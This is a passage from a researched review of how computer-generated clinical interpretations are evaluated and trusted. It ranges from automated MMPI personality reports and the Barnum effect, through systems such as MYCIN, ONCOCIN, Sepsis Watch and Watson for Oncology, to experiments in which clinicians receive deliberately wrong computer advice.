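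In the late 1950s, psychologists and psychiatrists at the Mayo Clinic began programming a computer to do this. Their program selected from a library of 62 statements, most tied to a high score on a single scale. Later programs wrote connected prose that resembled a consultant's letter, and one, the Caldwell Report, had a library of more than 30,000 sentences. In 1965 the drug company Roche began selling a postal service based on a program by the psychologist Raymond Fowler. Over the next 17 years, about a quarter of the eligible psychiatrists and psychologists in the United States used the service.

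There are two ways to decide which statements a program should print. In the actuarial method, developers collect test scores and independent facts about many people and find out which facts go with which scores. David Lachar did this for a different test, the Personality Inventory for Children. For example, 28 per cent of children with the lowest scores on the delinquency scale disliked school, compared with 70 per cent of those with the highest. The program could therefore print "dislikes school" for children who scored above a certain level, with a known chance of being right, at least for children like those in the study.

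The actuarial method was hard to apply to the MMPI because most people's patterns of scores did not match any of the published types. Most developers therefore had an expert write the rules, drawing on research where it existed and otherwise on clinical experience. Fowler called this the "automated clinician" and defended it as a stopgap until better statistics were available. He assumed that the expert would usually know more than the average psychologist. Moreland thinks microcomputers made this assumption less safe.

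Rules of this kind can make a report look more certain than the test behind it. Moreland shows two reports that another of Lachar's programs, for the MMPI, produced for almost identical people. Both have a high score on depression, but one scores above 69 on the hysteria scale and the other 69 or slightly less. The first report describes a person with "little genuine motivation to seek help" and a poor prognosis, while the second describes someone whose response to treatment "is often good". A single point can separate the two, and people's scores commonly vary by more than that when they retake a test. Someone who read only one report could not tell how close the person had come to receiving the other.

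### The Barnum effect

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept vague, generally true statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. In a demonstration that Bertram Forer published in 1949, students took a personality test, all received the same description, and rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5 on average. O'Dell (1972), in *P. T. Barnum Explores the Computer*, found that people did not rate a computer report based on their own test answers as more accurate than a generic one.

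The appeal of such reports is more likely to come from their wording than from the computer's prestige. Experimenters have tested the effect of prestige by changing the label on the same kind of report. In *Perceived Validity of Computer- Versus Clinician-Generated MMPI Reports*, Honaker, Hector and Harrell (1986) found that psychologists and graduate students rated MMPI reports as equally accurate whether the label named a computer or a psychologist. In *The Effects of Human Versus Computer Authorship*, Andrews and Gutkin (1991) likewise found that the supposed author did not affect how school staff judged a psychological report.

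The Barnum effect also threatens studies in which clinicians rate reports about their patients. Many developers validated their programs by sending clinicians a report and asking whether it was accurate. The psychologist James Butcher compared this to a policeman showing a witness one photograph and asking whether this is the culprit. Moreland found other weaknesses in these studies. In Lachar's study of his MMPI program, which covered 1,410 patients, clinicians were instructed to count a paragraph as accurate if they had no information about it. Some had spent as little as an hour with the patient, so an unknown share of the favorable ratings came from clinicians who could not judge whether the paragraph was accurate.

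The remedy is to add more photographs. Moreland and a colleague, Onstad, gave seven psychologists and a psychiatrist 86 pairs of reports from the Minnesota Report, a program that Butcher had developed. One report in each pair came from the patient's own scores. The other was a decoy based on a similar but different set of scores. The clinicians believed that they were comparing the ordinary program with an experimental version, and did not know which was which. They rated each section as accurate or inaccurate:

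| Section of the report | Genuine report rated accurate | Decoy rated accurate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the test profile | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| Behavioural stability | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Interpersonal relations | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% | 23 |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% | 31 |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% | 34 |

Clinicians accepted three-quarters of the decoy statements about behavioural stability, which came from another set of scores, so their approval of the genuine ones is little evidence that those statements fit the patient. The sections on symptoms and diagnosis had lower or middling approval but distinguished between patients much better. Including the decoys nearly reversed the ranking based on approval alone, in which behavioural stability was one of the program's best sections and symptoms the worst.

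The decoys came from similar profiles, which makes this a hard test. Some statements in a decoy were probably true of the patient, so the ratings in the third column do not measure the Barnum effect alone. The genuine reports did better in every section, which is evidence for the program. However, Moreland worked for the company that sold it, so an independent replication would be more persuasive.

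### Checking reports against the patient

A decoy can show that a report fits one patient better than another, but clinicians may still approve of a report because it repeats their own mistakes. Some investigators have therefore compared reports with separate information about the patient. Chase did both in a 1974 dissertation that Moreland reviews, asking clinicians for their opinions and making this comparison. The clinicians, who knew the patients, thought highly of the reports from Roche and Caldwell and poorly of those from a third company, Behaviordyne. But Chase also had other raters translate each report into a list of characteristics, and compared these lists with descriptions by psychologists who had worked with the patients or studied their histories. Behaviordyne's reports matched those descriptions best.

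The clinicians' comments suggest why. They complained about Behaviordyne's clumsy English and praised Caldwell's, so the quality of the writing may have made Caldwell's report seem more accurate than it was and hidden the merits of Behaviordyne's. However, the study covered only three MMPI profiles, so it is much better evidence that the two measures can disagree than that Behaviordyne had the best program.

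Chase also found that some information is lost when a psychologist writes a report. When MMPI experts rated the patients' characteristics directly from their scores, their ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with the independent descriptions. When other people rated the same characteristics from the experts' written reports, the correlation fell to 0.32. The share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) therefore fell from about 20 per cent to 10. A computer report needs to be compared with a human report, because comparing it with an expert's direct ratings would put the computer at a disadvantage.

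The independent information can be faulty too. Hedlund and colleagues compared a computer program's statements about 100 psychiatric patients at a military hospital with the patients' final hospital summaries. By this standard, 62 per cent of the symptoms the program reported were false positives. But hospital summaries often omit symptoms that a clinician would have noted at the time, so some of the program's apparent errors may have been gaps in the record. The patients also took the test on admission, while the summaries covered their whole stay.

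The largest comparison in Conoley and colleagues' volume is by Eyde, Kowal and Fishburne. They obtained reports from seven of the 14 MMPI programs then on sale, for 28 men at an army hospital or in an army survey. Twelve army psychologists read the men's case histories or questionnaires and judged the reports sentence by sentence. All 12 rated the reports on four of the men, which required each psychologist to judge 1,653 sentences.

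At the end, the psychologists ranked the seven programs for overall accuracy and agreed fairly well. The Minnesota Report came first. Behaviordyne, which had come first in Chase's comparison with outside descriptions, came last. The difference may be due to Chase's tiny sample or to changes in the programs over the decade between the studies. Writing style may also have influenced the army psychologists, too, since they read the reports in their original form, with the companies' names on them. For two patients with high scores on anxiety and depression, they judged about half of the Minnesota Report's relevant sentences fully accurate. The median across all seven programs was 35 per cent, with another 42 per cent somewhat accurate.

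The results were less useful for two soldiers with no high scores. Typically, half of the sentences about these men could not be rated because their files contained nothing relevant. A clinician in practice would have the same difficulty and might well let such sentences stand. Eyde and colleagues also calculated how reliable a single psychologist's ratings of the seven programs were. For three of the four shared cases, the typical correlation between two psychologists' ratings was between 0.44 and 0.49, and for the fourth it was only 0.16. Averaging the ratings of all 12 psychologists raised the reliability to at least 0.70. One clinician's opinion that a report "fits" is therefore weak evidence, even when the clinician can consult the file.

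### Matarazzo's charge and the 1986 guidelines

The reports were on sale before most of this evidence existed. In a 1983 editorial in *Science*, the psychologist Joseph Matarazzo warned that unqualified people might use them. He wanted to restrict them to qualified groups until research had shown that their validity did not depend on the user's training. The subtitle of his 1986 article in *American Psychologist* called the reports "Unvalidated plus all mean and no sigma". Sigma is the symbol for the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around the mean, or average, so he was objecting that the reports described the typical person with a given profile and neglected the differences between people.

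Fowler and Butcher replied in the same journal that year with *Critique of Matarazzo's Views on Computerized Testing: All Sigma and No Meaning*. Both had developed commercial programs, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also knew the research well. Defenders of computer reports could point out that a computer applies its rules consistently, stores more research than a psychologist can remember, and makes an expert's knowledge available to people who would never meet one. They could also say that human interpretations had low validity too. These are good arguments for comparing computers with clinicians, but they do not show that a particular commercial program is valid, and Matarazzo was largely right on this point. The psychologist Richard Lanyon had written in 1984 that a lack of demonstrated validity had become the norm.

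The American Psychological Association published its *Guidelines for Computer-Based Tests and Interpretations* in 1986, when its members were complaining about computerized tests every week. Bert Green, who helped write the guidelines, explains the reasoning behind them in Conoley and colleagues' volume. He thought Matarazzo had gone too far by seeming to condemn all computerized testing, when the real concern was interpretation. He repeats Matarazzo's example of a man who answered that he stayed at home most of the time and seldom went out. The computer report described him as reclusive and withdrawn, but he was in bed with a broken hip. His answers were true and correctly recorded, but the program had no question that would have revealed the reason for them.

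The guidelines therefore require a qualified professional to make the final decision and to consider the person's circumstances. But they also warn professionals against changing a report too readily. Much research had found that a well-designed statistical formula usually predicts better than a professional who has the same information. The professional can improve on it only with information that the formula lacks, so professionals should change a report "only for good and compelling reasons". Green admits that the guidelines support both sides, but the two pieces of advice are compatible. The broken hip is a good reason to overrule the report because it is new information. An impression that the patient is sociable is a weaker reason, especially if it comes from a short interview.

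The guidelines were less demanding of the companies. An early draft would have let reviewers examine a whole program, including its rules. The publishers refused, and the final version offers scholars only "adequate information" and "reasonable access". Green argues that little was lost, because a reviewer learns more by entering different sets of answers and comparing the reports than by reading thousands of lines of code. This is a sensible way to find contradictions or sudden jumps between reports, but a reviewer cannot learn from it which rules come from research and which from the developer's opinion. Clinicians have good reason to want to know that. Twenty years later, the review *Computer utilization and clinical judgment in psychological assessment reports* (2006) concluded that clinical judgement and computer interpretation each have weaknesses, and still had to advise clinicians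 to make sure they used only valid programs.

### When a wrong-looking output is a warning

A clinician's sense that something looks wrong can catch errors that a statistical test misses, even though the history of personality reports makes face validity seem misleading. The best-known example is from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. The most accurate model was a neural network, a program that learns from examples but whose internal calculations are very hard to interpret. Its area under the curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

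Another program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Clinicians could see that this was unsafe to act on, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors knew the danger and usually sent patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

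Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5 per cent die with intensive care, but 20 per cent would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 5 per cent risk for patients with asthma. It will also pass a test on new patients from the same hospital, because those with asthma receive intensive care too. But if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma will lose the intensive care that kept their risk low, and their death rate will rise to 20 per cent. The model correctly predicts how many of these patients die under present care, but the hospital needs to know how many would die if it changed that care.

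The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check. The investigators could have corrected for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns they had not noticed, so they decided not to use the network on patients despite its better score.

This kind of check works only when clinicians already know enough to recognise the mistake. If asthma had been a newly discovered disease, the rule might have looked like an interesting finding. Clinicians can also reject a true discovery because it is surprising. When an output looks wrong, the useful response is to find out why the program produced it. In the pneumonia project, the rule resulted from how the hospitals treated people with asthma, so the clinicians were right to doubt it.

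### Ratings of language models

Language models produce even more fluent text than the Caldwell Report, and investigators have again asked clinicians whether the results look good. In a widely cited 2023 study, Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to questions from a public internet forum. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 79 per cent of the comparisons. But those answers were about four times as long, and nobody knew what was wrong with the people who had asked. Like the early surveys of MMPI reports, the study measured how good the output looked to professionals.

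Later studies have made the ratings more specific. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for good answers in 5,000 health conversations, such as advice that the answer must include or a danger that it must mention. A separate model then checks each answer against the criteria. Like rating a report sentence by sentence, this is an improvement on asking for an overall impression. But the standard is still expert opinion, so if physicians disagree about a treatment, as MYCIN's judges did about penicillin, the score will depend partly on which of them wrote the criteria.

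Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, combined ratings with a more independent standard. Actors played patients in typed conversations with either a language model called AMIE or a primary care physician. Specialists rated AMIE higher on most qualities, including empathy. Each actor's script was based on a known diagnosis, so the investigators could count how often AMIE and the physicians included the right disease in their lists of possible diagnoses. AMIE did better on this measure too, which makes the specialists' preference more credible. But a scripted patient has a disease chosen in advance and answers as the script directs, and most physicians are not used to consulting by typed messages.

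Testing whether better-rated care leads to better health requires studying real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) assessed both the quality of care and patients' health at clinics in Nairobi. Physicians who reviewed the records found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors when clinicians had help from a language model. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better showed no statistically significant difference. The reviewers may have been counting errors that mattered little to patients, or the benefit may have been too small to detect among people who mostly recover anyway.

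## Case studies of systems built with their users

Specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions about as highly as their colleagues', but doctors never used the program in routine care. Its developers decided that good advice was not enough to get doctors to use a program, and built their next system with the oncologists who would use it. Many later teams have also involved users. Users can make a program fit their work and find errors in it, but a program that fits well may still give wrong advice.

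### How users take part

Development often begins with a specialist explaining how to decide a case, and the developers turn the explanation into rules or probabilities. If the program learns from data, clinicians instead advise on which measurements matter and what should count as a case of the disease. The team then agrees on definitions and thresholds, such as the temperature that counts as a fever and the risk score at which the program alerts someone. Users try prototypes, which may be no more than mocked-up screens, and point out what is missing or annoying. Before launch, the program can run silently, calculating its output from live data without showing it to the staff treating the patients. Training follows, and after launch users report faults for the developers to fix.

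Eliciting knowledge can take years. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how a team at the University of Pittsburgh did it for INTERNIST-1, a program that matched a patient's findings against disease profiles. The computer scientist Harry Pople had Jack Myers, a renowned diagnostician, think aloud while solving difficult cases, and analysed his logic. They used this analysis to build a first program that reasoned from the causes of disease, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and they abandoned it after a year.

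Myers chose to rely on published research, although he had a photographic memory and could have supplied much of the knowledge himself. For each disease, a student or doctor spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 articles and listed in a profile only findings that at least two separate groups had reported, an average of 85 per disease. Myers led a seminar that checked the wording of each profile and compared its numbers with those of similar diseases. If the program later missed a confirmed diagnosis, he looked for a gap in the profile but filled it only if the literature supported the change. Without such a rule, developers can adjust a program until it gets their test cases right and learn little about how it will do on new ones.

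In a later study, experts at seven sites used the team's software to profile the same disease, an abscess near the kidney, and their profiles were very similar. Miller reasonably takes this as evidence that the method is reproducible. But all the experts worked from the same 109 articles, so an error in those articles could have appeared in every profile.

### Why MYCIN stayed off the wards

In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's developers describe the obstacles the program faced. Some had little to do with users. Two of the project's experts in infectious disease were leaving Stanford, money to extend the program's knowledge was hard to find, and the developers had begun to see design flaws that they preferred to fix in a new system. But the program worked, and they could have tested it in the clinic with little extra effort. They decided not to because they were convinced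 that doctors would not accept it.

Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. When the shared research machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

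MYCIN's developers designed it to run the consultation as a series of questions because computers at the time could handle one-word answers but not a doctor's own description of a patient. A doctor who knew a crucial fact therefore could not enter it until the relevant question appeared.

Wendt, Knaup-Gregori and Winter (2000), in *Decision Support in Medicine*, discuss such problems with a formula for the usefulness of information:

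> usefulness = (relevance × validity) / work

The formula serves to organize the reasons for poor acceptance rather than calculate usefulness, since its quantities are hard to measure. On this account, MYCIN's advice was valid, but getting it took so much work that it was of little use. The formula also implies that halving the work raises usefulness as much as doubling the validity would. A team can therefore make a program far more useful, and presumably more popular, without changing the quality of its advice.

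The developers' explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody tried MYCIN on the wards, so nobody knows how many doctors would have spent half an hour using it for a patient dying of meningitis. The developers stopped active work on it in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge seriously out of date. Doctors who had learned to trust it in 1978 would have needed to notice when its advice was no longer reliable.

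### ONCOCIN and the clinic's own form

The same group began designing ONCOCIN in July 1979. The program advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, called protocols. The protocol documents already set out much of the knowledge the program needed. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* lists making computer technology more acceptable to physicians among the project's research aims.

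The team of 29 included computer scientists, clinicians, statisticians and support staff. One of its first tasks was to study how information moved through Stanford's oncology clinic. At each visit, the oncologist filled in a new column on a paper form called a flow sheet, and the team decided that the program should take over this task instead of adding another. Programmers showed mock-ups to people with little or no computer experience, revised them in response to comments, and showed them again until everyone was satisfied.

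The resulting screen looked like the paper form. Doctors entered data on a pad of 21 keys with the numbers arranged as on a push-button telephone. One key was labelled "Next Blank" because "Next Field" would have meant little to someone new to computers. Apart from a few essential items, such as the white cell count, doctors could enter what they thought relevant, in any order. The program worked out its recommendation while they typed, and they could accept or change it. A session took five to seven minutes, and half an hour's training was enough.

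The clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in May 1981. A data manager stayed on hand to help, and with the oncologists on the team collected complaints and suggestions, which led to several changes:

| What doctors disliked or wanted | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| The program interrupted data entry with extra questions | It placed the questions later in the form and made them optional |
| The program demanded a reason for even tiny changes of dose | Oncologists set a range for each drug within which no reason was needed |
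| Doctors wanted the program to write a note on each visit | The program printed a progress note for them to check and sign |
| The program was available only three mornings a week | It became available whenever one of its patients had an appointment |

The printed note immediately made the program more attractive because it saved doctors from dictating one. Staff at LDS Hospital similarly valued the laboratory results most in HELP. Both features gave people a reason to use the system that was unrelated to the quality of its advice.

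The change to the doses improved the advice, because the original program had not allowed for the fact that a different size of pill may be more convenient for a patient and alter the dose only slightly. The team also made ONCOCIN recommend the dose the doctor had prescribed at the previous visit, provided it fell within the acceptable range. This is sensible, since small differences in dose may not matter, but it also guarantees that doctors and the program will agree more often. An evaluation that counted accepted recommendations would have shown an improvement even if patients' treatment had not changed.

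The oncologists who helped build ONCOCIN also checked that its recommendations were reasonable. This let them catch a misreading of a protocol, but not a mistaken belief that they all shared. The team recognized that measuring use alone was not enough and separately studied doctors' attitudes, the completeness of the records and the quality of treatment decisions.

### The "Greek Oracle"

ONCOCIN left the doctor largely in control, unlike most earlier diagnostic programs. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argue that the ambitious design of these early programs contributed to their poor acceptance. They call a program a "Greek Oracle" if the physician hands it a case, answers its questions, and then waits for its diagnosis.

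INTERNIST-1's developers criticized their own project. A doctor using the program had to translate the patient's findings into its vocabulary of some 5,000 terms, enter them, and watch it work through the case, which typically took 60 to 90 minutes in all. Miller recalls that the team came to see that clinicians rarely lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. They need help with a particular point, and a program that takes over the whole case wastes what they already know. Shortliffe endorsed this criticism in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* in 1991, although his own program, MYCIN, had followed the same model. He thought such programs gave physicians too little control and made too little use of their skill as observers.

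The team responded with Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which used INTERNIST-1's disease profiles but ran on a personal computer and answered within seconds or a few minutes. Doctors could look up the findings of a disease or enter a few findings and see what might explain them. They could also enter their own diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient did not have, and other findings worth checking. With this last function, doctors could weigh specific evidence, such as a missing finding that might be a reason to reconsider, instead of only accepting or refusing a verdict.

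QMR required a user who could judge its suggestions. In one of Miller's examples, a doctor enters a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red blood cells. The program lists 135 possible diagnoses, starting with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. An experienced internist can quickly dismiss most of the list, but a less experienced doctor may not know which to dismiss. The new design also did not bring wide use. HCPLive, a medical news site, reports that QMR had several hundred physician subscribers at its peak.

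### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Machine learning changed what users contribute to a system, because nobody has to write its rules. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Clinicians at Duke Health in North Carolina proposed the project in 2015, and the program went live in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in November 2018. Physicians, nurses, statisticians, data scientists and managers designed it together. The hospital estimated that the work took about 8,000 hours, not counting the time of students and trainees.

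Clinicians made several of the main decisions. An earlier warning system had produced so many alerts that staff grew tired of them, so the team sent the new alerts to a nurse on the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly deteriorate anywhere in the hospital, instead of to the emergency department. The nurse checked the patient's chart and telephoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat. Clinicians also chose the measurements and time windows that would define sepsis. They gave priority to positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill. They also accepted a neural network that nobody could interpret, because it performed better.

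Nurses met the designers repeatedly to work on the screens. The first version had a "snooze" state that hid a patient for 12 hours, and the second kept every patient visible. A patient can deteriorate badly in 12 hours, so the change may well have prevented a dangerous omission.

The program ran silently for three months before the launch so the team could correct mismatches in the data and settle the threshold for calling a patient high-risk. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, with instructions to contact the treating team if a patient needed immediate help.

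Any alert threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed cases. In an invented example, 20 of 200 patients have sepsis. A low threshold might flag 16 of them and 64 other patients, so the nurse makes 80 calls, 20 per cent of them correct, and the program misses four patients with sepsis. A higher threshold might flag 10 patients with sepsis and 10 without, so the nurse makes only 20 calls, half of them correct, but the program misses 10 patients with sepsis. Busy staff will probably think the program is more accurate at the higher threshold, because they receive every false alarm and may never learn of a missed case. Reviewing only high-risk cases has the same weakness, because it can reveal false alarms but not patients the program missed.

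To build trust, the team also spent nearly a dozen hours a week in the four weeks before the launch developing relationships between the nurses and physicians, who had rarely worked together. The statisticians and developers had little contact with frontline staff during this period. Clinicians who had helped design the program promoted it to their colleagues as a home-grown solution, and the team called it a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence".

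These were effective ways to introduce a program, and some were also good for patients, since an alert is useless if the nurse and physician do not talk. But a colleague's enthusiasm is weak evidence of accuracy unless the colleague has seen how often the program is wrong. Avoiding the words "artificial intelligence" may have prevented prejudice against the program, but it may also have kept some staff from asking questions they would have asked about an AI system.

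Nurses used Sepsis Watch throughout the six-month pilot. Their comments led to further changes, such as telephoning the patient's own nurse about outstanding treatments instead of relying on the charge nurse to pass on the message. In June 2019 Duke extended the program to two community hospitals.

### What the nurses and physicians thought of it

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from early 2019 with eight of the rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians. Three of the nurses and one of the physicians had helped develop the program. The nurses praised its accuracy and thought it much better than the warning score they had used before. The physicians trusted it less. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about them, and said that many of the false alarms were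 for conditions such as flare-ups of chronic lung disease.

The nurses' larger part in the design is one possible reason for their greater trust, but there are others. The nurses were the program's main users and were trained in person, while the physicians learned of it from meetings and emails. Calls interrupted the physicians' work, and several physicians thought they were already good at spotting sepsis. With 15 volunteers, the study cannot separate these explanations.

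The two groups also saw different evidence. The nurses believed the program had improved care partly because the implementation team sent them data on its success. Sendak and colleagues list the eight measures in the weekly reports. Four counted patients or timed their progress through the program, and four recorded whether patients on the treatment list received the recommended tests and antibiotics within three hours. None counted missed cases or false alarms. A patient joined the treatment list only after a physician had confirmed the need for treatment, so the reports could show excellent results even if the program missed many patients. The physicians treated everyone, so they were better placed to notice missed cases. Several asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the program had caught, which would have helped them judge whether to trust it more.

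One physician complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour later. The model did use clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics, as inputs because this improved its predictions. A doctor's order is good evidence that a patient may be infected. But if the order raises the patient's score, the call partly repeats the physician's own suspicion, and the physician may mistake it for a second opinion. For the same reason, the model could perform well on past records and still add little to what the doctor already thought.

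### Watson for Oncology

The Duke clinicians built a program for their own hospital, whereas IBM developed Watson for Oncology with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to other hospitals around the world. The specialists taught the program their preferred treatments, largely with invented cases. For each new patient, it sorted the treatment options into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. The New York doctors were deeply involved in developing the program, but doctors who used it in India or South Korea had no part in that work.

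Hospitals that tried the program often measured how well it agreed with their own doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared its recommendations with a cancer board's decisions on 638 breast cancers in Bengaluru, India, and reported agreement in 93 per cent. They counted agreement whenever the board's choice was in the program's top two categories. Because treatments had changed since some of the original decisions, the board also reconsidered the cases where it had disagreed with the program, without knowing the program's answer. It did not reconsider the cases where they had agreed, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

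Even a perfect count of how often the program and the doctors agreed would not have shown which was right. Doctors in East Asia often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug not licensed in the United States, so a program trained in New York might disagree with them without either being mistaken. High agreement is also hard to interpret, because a program that always matched the local doctors would never change a treatment, and patients could not benefit from its choices. Comparing the program with doctors elsewhere is less circular than asking the New York specialists to grade a program they had trained, but it has the same limits as the experts' ratings of MYCIN.

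In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson for Oncology's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. Memorial Sloan Kettering's reputation was a reason to take the program seriously, but not a substitute for testing whether patients did better when doctors followed its recommendations.

### Does involvement earn trust?

The case for involving users is strong if the aim is a system that people will use. Colreavy (2000), in *Lack of Adequate Medical Involvement in Patient Centred Information Technology*, calls doctors' absence from development the major reason that many clinical systems fail. The contrast between MYCIN and ONCOCIN seems to support him, although ONCOCIN also had a more suitable task, and MYCIN had involved physicians too, mainly as sources of knowledge. Colreavy quotes with approval a remark that the excellence of the computer system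 is "of relatively little consequence" to whether it succeeds. If that is true, the fact that clinicians use a system is very poor evidence that it is excellent.

Users' involvement justifies more trust when it corrects something that affects the output or how staff act on it, as with ONCOCIN's dose ranges and the removal of Sepsis Watch's snooze. A familiar form, a convenient keypad or a respected colleague's support makes clinicians more willing to use the output whether it is right or wrong. Wendt and colleagues observe that users may remain unconvinced by valid information. They want systems to explain their results so that users can recognize when they are valid. Believing invalid information is at least as serious a mistake, and clinicians who have spent two years on a program may be especially prone to it because they want the program to work.

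Few studies can show whether clinicians' trust is warranted, because investigators have tended to measure accuracy and acceptance separately. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), many of whom had helped build Duke's model, validated it on the hospital's own patients. Valan and colleagues later provided a more independent check by testing it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system. These studies measured the accuracy of the model's predictions and the interviews recorded clinicians' opinions, so neither can establish whether the nurses and physicians acted on the right alerts and dismissed the wrong ones. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a broader review of models that hospitals had put into use, found that studies varied too much in design and outcome to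 pool.

Readers can also mistake adoption for benefit. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment at Duke, citing as evidence that 62 per cent of patients received antibiotics within three hours and 90 per cent had blood cultures. Both figures come from the months before Sepsis Watch was launched. Sendak and colleagues reported no clinical results and listed this as a limitation of their study.

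Developers can test their own program without circularity if someone else has determined the correct answers. In 1982 Miller, Pople and Myers evaluated INTERNIST-1 on difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with their diagnoses. The program performed impressively, but the test also exposed faults that years of careful work on the disease profiles had not removed. For example, the program could not properly represent the order in which symptoms appeared. In appendicitis, pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had lower-right pain and fever for a long time before pain began around the navel. INTERNIST-1 could distinguish these two patients only by whether the user had entered the abdominal pain as acute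 or chronic.

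## Experiments in which the computer is wrong

Experimenters study how clinicians respond to a program's mistakes by choosing cases with a known diagnosis, attaching wrong advice to some of them, and counting how often clinicians follow it. This is difficult in daily practice, where nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. Data on the program's accuracy or its users' opinion of it do not show what clinicians do when it makes a mistake.

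### What to compare wrong advice with

Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written cases or stored images rather than their own patients. The investigators either invent the wrong advice or pick cases in which a real program was wrong. They usually present all the advice as the output of one system, without saying that some of it is wrong. In some studies each clinician judges the same cases twice, with and without the computer, several weeks apart so that their memory of the first answer fades.

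The measured effect of wrong advice depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that clinicians diagnose 75 per cent of cases correctly on their own, 85 per cent with correct advice and 60 per cent with wrong advice. An experiment that compares wrong advice with correct advice will show a gap of 25 points. Ten of those points are the benefit of correct advice, and the other 15 are mistakes the clinicians would not have made alone. A hospital whose doctors now work without a program needs to know the 15-point figure, which an experiment cannot measure without an unaided group.

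### From diagnostic programs to mammograms

In *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation*, Friedman and colleagues (1999) tested two diagnostic programs, QMR and a similar one called ILIAD. The programs made enough mistakes that the researchers did not need to invent wrong advice. The 216 participants, from medical students to senior physicians, listed possible diagnoses for difficult cases before and after using one of the programs. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5 per cent of cases before and 45.4 per cent after. The six-point gain is the net effect of clinicians finding the right diagnosis with the program's help in some cases and dropping a right diagnosis they already had in others.

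In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai and colleagues (2003) had thirty internal medicine residents read ten electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), some with the computer's reading and some without. Overall, seeing the computer's readings raised the share of findings that residents interpreted correctly from 48.9 to 55.4 per cent. When a reading was wrong, residents who saw it agreed with it 67.7 per cent of the time, but those who had not seen it made the same mistake 34.6 per cent of the time. The agreement rate alone would therefore overstate the computer's influence about twofold.

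As Sánchez describes the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested grades they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

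| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

These falls reflect both the harm of wrong suggestions and the loss of correct ones, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures. Still, inexperienced radiologists would presumably grade far more than a fifth of mammograms correctly on their own, so wrong suggestions probably caused a good part of their fall. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have mattered less than expected. The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment on suggested diagnoses in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect how readily physicians accepted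 the later ones.

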